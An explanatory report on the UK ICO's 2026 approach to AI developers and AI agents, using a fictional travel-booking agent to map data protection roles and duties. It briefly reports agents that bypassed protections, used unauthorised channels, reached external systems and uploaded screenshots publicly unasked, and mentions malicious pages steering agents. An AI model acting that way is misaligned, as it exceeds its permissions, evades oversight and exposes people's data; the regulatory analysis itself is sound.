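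In June 2026 the ICO faced a threat of legal action over accusations that it had ignored thousands of complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Critics called its new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin". The accusation matters to the woman in Leeds, who might have to complain to the ICO if Larkmoor refused to erase her post. It shows that people were dissatisfied with how the ICO handles individual cases, but not that the ICO was lenient with AI developers, since handling complaints and supervising a few large companies are different jobs. It may suggest that the ICO lacks the staff to do both well.

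Edwards resigned the same month. Readers can infer almost nothing from his departure about the programme, which had begun the year before. Press coverage of the October announcement does not link the two.

The change from a single Commissioner to a board came too late to have shaped the choice of supervision, but it could matter more in the long run because the board could give the developers' promises a higher or lower priority. Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* says the plans for 2026 included a new multi-year strategy as well as the new board.

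The ICO's growth commitments are the most plausible sign of political influence. It made five of them to ministers in January 2025, the year it set up the supervision programme, including one to produce a single set of rules for developing and using AI. In a letter a year later, the ICO (2026) said its guiding principles were maximising clarity, reducing friction and building public trust, and estimated that it had generated about £233 million in economic value for businesses over five years. Privacy Laws & Business describes the regulator as "faced with achieving the goals of the growth agenda" when it drew up its AI plans. The 2025 Act also requires the ICO to consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition.

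The ICO promises "regulatory certainty" in the title of its October report, and it used the same phrase when it told ministers about its AI work in May. This shows that it presents its supervision of developers as good for business. The evidence on whether it also asked less of them for that reason is circumstantial. A regulator with no interest in growth might also have chosen supervision, given the uncertain law and the Clearview litigation.

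Some evidence also suggests that growth commitments did not stop the ICO from enforcing. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a data breach, and in February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million over its handling of children's data. It opened the Grok investigations four days after the date of its January letter to ministers. These cases involved a cyberattack, children and sexualised images, where the harm was easy to see and the law fairly clear. They show that the ICO will still punish large companies, but not that it would punish one for using an old forum post in a way no one can see.

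Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* notes that the ICO has promised updated guidance on its approach to enforcement, following a consultation in October 2025. The guidance may soon give companies a better idea of when to expect a fine. It would be most useful to AI developers if it also explained when breaking a commitment leads to an enforcement notice.

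## What the ICO is asking about AI agents

The ten developers' commitments mostly concern data they collected before anyone used their models. An AI agent also takes in personal data while it works, and the company responsible for it often cannot know in advance whose data that will be.

A typical agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that can search a mailbox, open a web page or fill in a form. The user gives it a goal. The model produces a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input for the next step. If the tools fetch an email from the user's sister, the model processes her data too. The agent may then pass some of it to an outside service or save it in a memory file for later tasks.

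A developer can filter a training set before training starts, but an agent handles different data in every task. It also needs some details that a training filter would remove, such as the names and passport numbers required to book a flight. Agents make compliance easier in one respect, because their memory files and logs are ordinary records. A company can find and delete a person's data in them, which it cannot do reliably with a model's weights. Deletion becomes harder once the agent has sent the data to someone else.

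### Who is responsible when an agent books a trip

Suppose the brother of the woman in Leeds wants to take her to Lisbon for a weekend. He uses an AI agent from Fernway, a fictional company that rents its language model from a larger developer. He connects his mailbox, calendar and bank card to it, and lets it spend up to £600 without asking him.

| Step | Personal data that moves | Probable controller |
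|---|---|---|
| He types his request | Both names, the dates and the budget go to Fernway | Fernway |
| The agent searches his mailbox and calendar | Fernway receives her passport number and an email about her new epilepsy medication | Fernway for this use; the email company for running the mailbox |
| Fernway sends the text to the model | All of the above goes to the model's developer | Fernway; also the developer, if it keeps the text for its own purposes |
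| The agent compares flights and hotels | Dates, and perhaps a request for a room near a hospital, go to several travel sites | Fernway for sending the data; each site for its own use of it |
| The agent books | Names, dates of birth, passport numbers and card details go to an airline, a hotel and a payment company | Fernway for sending the data; each recipient for its own use of it |
| The agent saves a note for next time | "Sister has epilepsy" goes into its memory | Fernway |

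If the model's developer only follows Fernway's instructions, it is a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The brother is not a controller, because the UK GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons, but Fernway cannot use that exemption. If the brother's employer had deployed the same agent to book a business trip, the employer would probably be the controller for most of these steps and Fernway its processor. The roles therefore depend on who uses the agent and why, even when the software and data are identical.

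SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that different organisations may supply an agent's model, its tools, its data sources and the orchestration layer, which is the software that coordinates them. The ICO acknowledged in its 2024 consultation that responsibility is hard to allocate in generative AI supply chains. Agents make this harder because they can choose some of their suppliers during the task. Fernway's lawyers could not have signed a contract in advance with every hotel site the agent might visit.

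Agents can also take steps nobody asked for. The consultancy Steelwise, which published *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), describes a case in which coding agents uploaded more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations to public code repositories. No attacker was involved. The agents had been told to show their work, and they used the repositories because they could not attach images. If Fernway's agent shared the sister's medication details in this way during a business trip, the employer could say it never gave that instruction, and Fernway could say it had only supplied a tool. Under the UK GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use data becomes a controller for that use, but the law does not specify whether a company "decides" something when its software does it unexpectedly.

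### From early warnings to enquiries

The ICO had set out its early thinking on agents in a Tech Futures report in January 2026. It described many uses of agents as unproven or still in development, and sketched four scenarios for the next two to five years. The new risks it listed included unclear division of responsibility between companies, purposes for using data that are broad enough to cover almost anything, unintended inferences about health and other sensitive matters, and personal assistants that gather a lot of information in one place. In the closing chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO told readers not to treat the report as guidance or as a statement of what it expected from companies.

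Nine months later, in October, the ICO disclosed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Poireault, the enquiries concerned recent testing and deployment of agents. The ICO referred to reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached external systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" to the world, according to a headline in Poireault's magazine.

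Neither Poireault nor Stan reports which incident each enquiry concerns, or whether an agent reached anyone's personal data. The second point matters because the ICO's powers under the UK GDPR apply only where personal data is involved. An agent's break-in to a system that held no personal data could still be serious, but it would mostly be a matter for other authorities. The ICO's interest in AISI suggests that it is looking at tests as well as products. An agent that escapes a test environment can reach real people's records even if no customer has used it.

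Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, a comment written on the day of the announcement, stresses that the ICO was still making enquiries, had imposed no penalties and had found nobody in breach. The enquiries are separate from the formal investigation into Grok.

Nevinson, the ICO director who commented on the developers' commitments, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's Tech Futures report, explains why. Agents are not legal entities, so an organisation cannot pass its responsibility to one. Developers and deployers (organisations that put agents to use) may not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

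The security duty in the UK GDPR requires appropriate measures, not perfect ones. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to hold a company responsible for something it could not have foreseen. If Fernway had tested its agent thoroughly, limited its access and kept a way to stop it, it might have met that duty even if the agent still leaked an email. But if Fernway had given the agent ten years of messages to book one weekend away, it would probably have broken the rule against processing more data than necessary, whether or not anything leaked.

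### What an organisation would have to show

The ICO's 37-page call for evidence was open from 8 October to 20 November 2026. It has six themes, and *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each covers a challenge, the ICO's expectations and the evidence it wants. A second article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026), counts 30 requests for evidence across the themes. The document creates no new obligations, and nobody had to respond, but it shows how the ICO currently reads the law. A company like Fernway can therefore use it to anticipate questions an inspector might ask.

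Five of the requests are about security. The ICO wants to know how companies isolate sessions, so that one user's data cannot appear in another user's task, and how they identify each agent and record its actions in logs that reveal tampering. Fernway would have to show that its agent can open only the messages it needs and that its access ends after the booking. Fernway should also have tested whether a malicious web page or email could cause the agent to send information to the wrong place, a risk Heaton raises. A complete log of what the agent read would contain a second copy of the sister's email, so Fernway could record which message the agent opened and leave out the contents.

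Eight of the requests concern transparency, more than any other theme, and some go into detail about interface design. The ICO asks about summaries after each task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. Fernway could tell the brother that its agent had opened 14 emails, sent two passport numbers to an airline and saved one note about his sister. That would be much more useful than a privacy policy, and he could delete the note. But the sister would not see the summary. Fernway obtained her data from someone else, so it must give her information under Article 14 unless an exemption applies. Fernway may have her email address, which would make it harder to argue that contacting her takes disproportionate effort.

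Her position would be worse if Fernway's agent negotiated with a hotel's agent in messages no person reads. The ICO warned in January that communication between agents could make it increasingly difficult to work out where information goes. If she later asked Fernway to erase her data, Fernway would normally have to tell the companies that had received the data about her request. It could do that only if it had kept a record of them.

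On accountability, the five requests include what developers should tell deployers so that everyone can work out who is a controller and who is a processor. Fernway would need a written version of the table above, covering each supplier, with supporting evidence. In its November report on advertising, the ICO said organisations need evidence about their suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. A contractual promise from the model's developer not to keep the sister's email would be a start, but Fernway should also find out how long the developer keeps its logs.

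Organisations must also know which agents they are running. Heaton notes that office software and browsers businesses already pay for now include agent features, and that staff may have switched them on without thinking of it as a decision. He tells businesses that the company that built the tool is mostly not the one responsible. This is sensible advice for a business that might otherwise blame its supplier, but it goes a little further than the ICO, which said in January that suppliers must govern their systems properly before selling them and make sure they suit customers' tasks.

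The ICO treats automated decisions as a separate theme and makes five requests about them. A choice of hotel would rarely affect anyone seriously enough to trigger the special rules, but a decision about travel insurance might. Suppose an insurer uses one agent to gather the sister's details, another to estimate her medical risk and a third to refuse her cover, with no meaningful human involvement. If the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, the insurer must tell her about the decision and let her contest it and get a person to intervene. Further limits apply because the decision uses health data.

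The ICO asks how logging can support multi-stage decisions like this one. The insurer would have to show that a reviewer could trace the refusal back to the fact that caused it and had the authority to change the result. Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a 20-step task has about an 18% chance of at least one mistake. A false statement that the sister had a seizure last month could pass from the first agent to the third without anybody noticing. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* highlights the ICO's view that the accuracy required may depend on the risk of harm, so the insurer would need stricter checks than a company whose agent only remembers seat preferences.

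The ICO makes only three requests under the theme of fairness and purpose limitation, which is surprising, since an agent's freedom to find new uses for data is one of its most distinctive features. The ICO wants real examples of compatibility assessments, in which a company explains why a new use of data fits the purpose it was collected for. If Fernway wanted to use the note about epilepsy to recommend medical products, it would have to consider what the sister expected when she wrote to her brother, how sensitive the information is and what could happen to her as a result, and the new use would almost certainly fail the assessment. Fernway could try to avoid the assessment by defining its original purpose as "helping users with everyday tasks", but in January the ICO warned against purposes that broad.

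The ICO makes four requests under the last theme, lawful processing. In one, it asks how companies carry out legitimate interests assessments for training orchestrator models, which plan a task and divide it among tools or other agents. Records of past tasks are obvious training material for such a model, and they would include the brother's mailbox. Fernway would have to justify that training separately from the booking.

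Fernway needs two justifications even for the booking. It can rely on its contract with the brother for his data, but his sister has no contract with it, so it would probably have to use legitimate interests for her name and passport number. It would also need an Article 9 condition to use her email about medication, most likely her own explicit consent. The ICO suggested in January that organisations could instead restrict an agent's ability to infer or use sensitive data. Fernway could block medical information by default and let the brother ask his sister what she needs. This would make the assistant slightly less convenient, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for not using her health information.

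### Who was likely to answer

The call ends with seven further questions about adoption, barriers and benefits, including whether uncertainty over data protection has delayed or stopped any deployments. Companies have an interest in saying yes. The ICO can still learn from their answers, but a delay may also mean that the law worked, for example if a company held back an agent because it could not keep customers' records separate.

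Heaton reports that the ICO addressed the call to "developers, deployers and other experts". He adds that small firms are heard least in these exercises. People like the sister are even less likely to take part, because most will not know that an agent has read their emails. The ICO would need another way to find out how agents affect them, such as doing research with the public or analysing complaints.

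The ICO also told respondents that policy alone cannot solve many of the problems and that organisational and technical solutions are needed too. This is reasonable, because guidance cannot make an agent ignore a malicious web page, though it can set out what a company should test before giving the agent access to a mailbox.

### Guidance and the statutory code

The ICO had decided to write guidance on agents before it asked for evidence. It promised the guidance in its letter to ministers on 29 May 2026, replying to them, along with the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Privacy Laws & Business reports that the guidance will explain how to make agents comply with the UK GDPR. Whittaker, in *Artificial intelligence ICO set outs its plan for safe AI innovation*, identifies the letter's two aims as giving the public meaningful control over how AI systems use their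 data and giving organisations clarity about the law.

Responses to the call will inform both the code and the guidance on agents. Whittaker calls the code the most significant commitment for businesses and says it will set binding expectations. "Binding" slightly overstates the code's force, because departing from it would not in itself be unlawful. The guidance will carry less formal weight, but it may be more useful to Fernway if it includes worked examples of who the controller is.

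Progress on the code has been slow. In January 2026 the ICO told ministers that it had been working with the government on the secondary legislation needed to make the code statutory. It now has a legal duty to produce one. The code will draw on separate guidance about automated decisions and profiling. The ICO had promised to consult on that guidance by the end of 2025, but Slaughter and May reported in February that the consultation had slipped to "Winter 2025/2026". In March, the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) scheduled the draft for "the coming months". The advertising report of 13 November still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and its summary gave no publication date for the code.

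That report came out a week before the call closed and gives the best indication of the ICO's likely approach. Its central finding is that agents create no new data protection requirements for online advertising, though they may change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. The ICO and three other British regulators had taken a similar view in March in *The Future of Agentic AI*. According to Rijo, that paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy and concludes that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply. The guidance on agents is therefore unlikely to set special, lighter duties for them.

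The ICO took almost three months to publish its conclusions after the last part of its 2024 consultation closed. At the same pace, it would publish its conclusions on agents in February 2027.

The government could also change the law while the ICO is still explaining it. The government's call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, lists difficulties with lawful bases, special category data, data minimisation, purpose limitation, individual rights, and roles and responsibilities. Most of these are also on the ICO's list for agents. If ministers amended the rules on any of them, the ICO might have to revise guidance it had just published.
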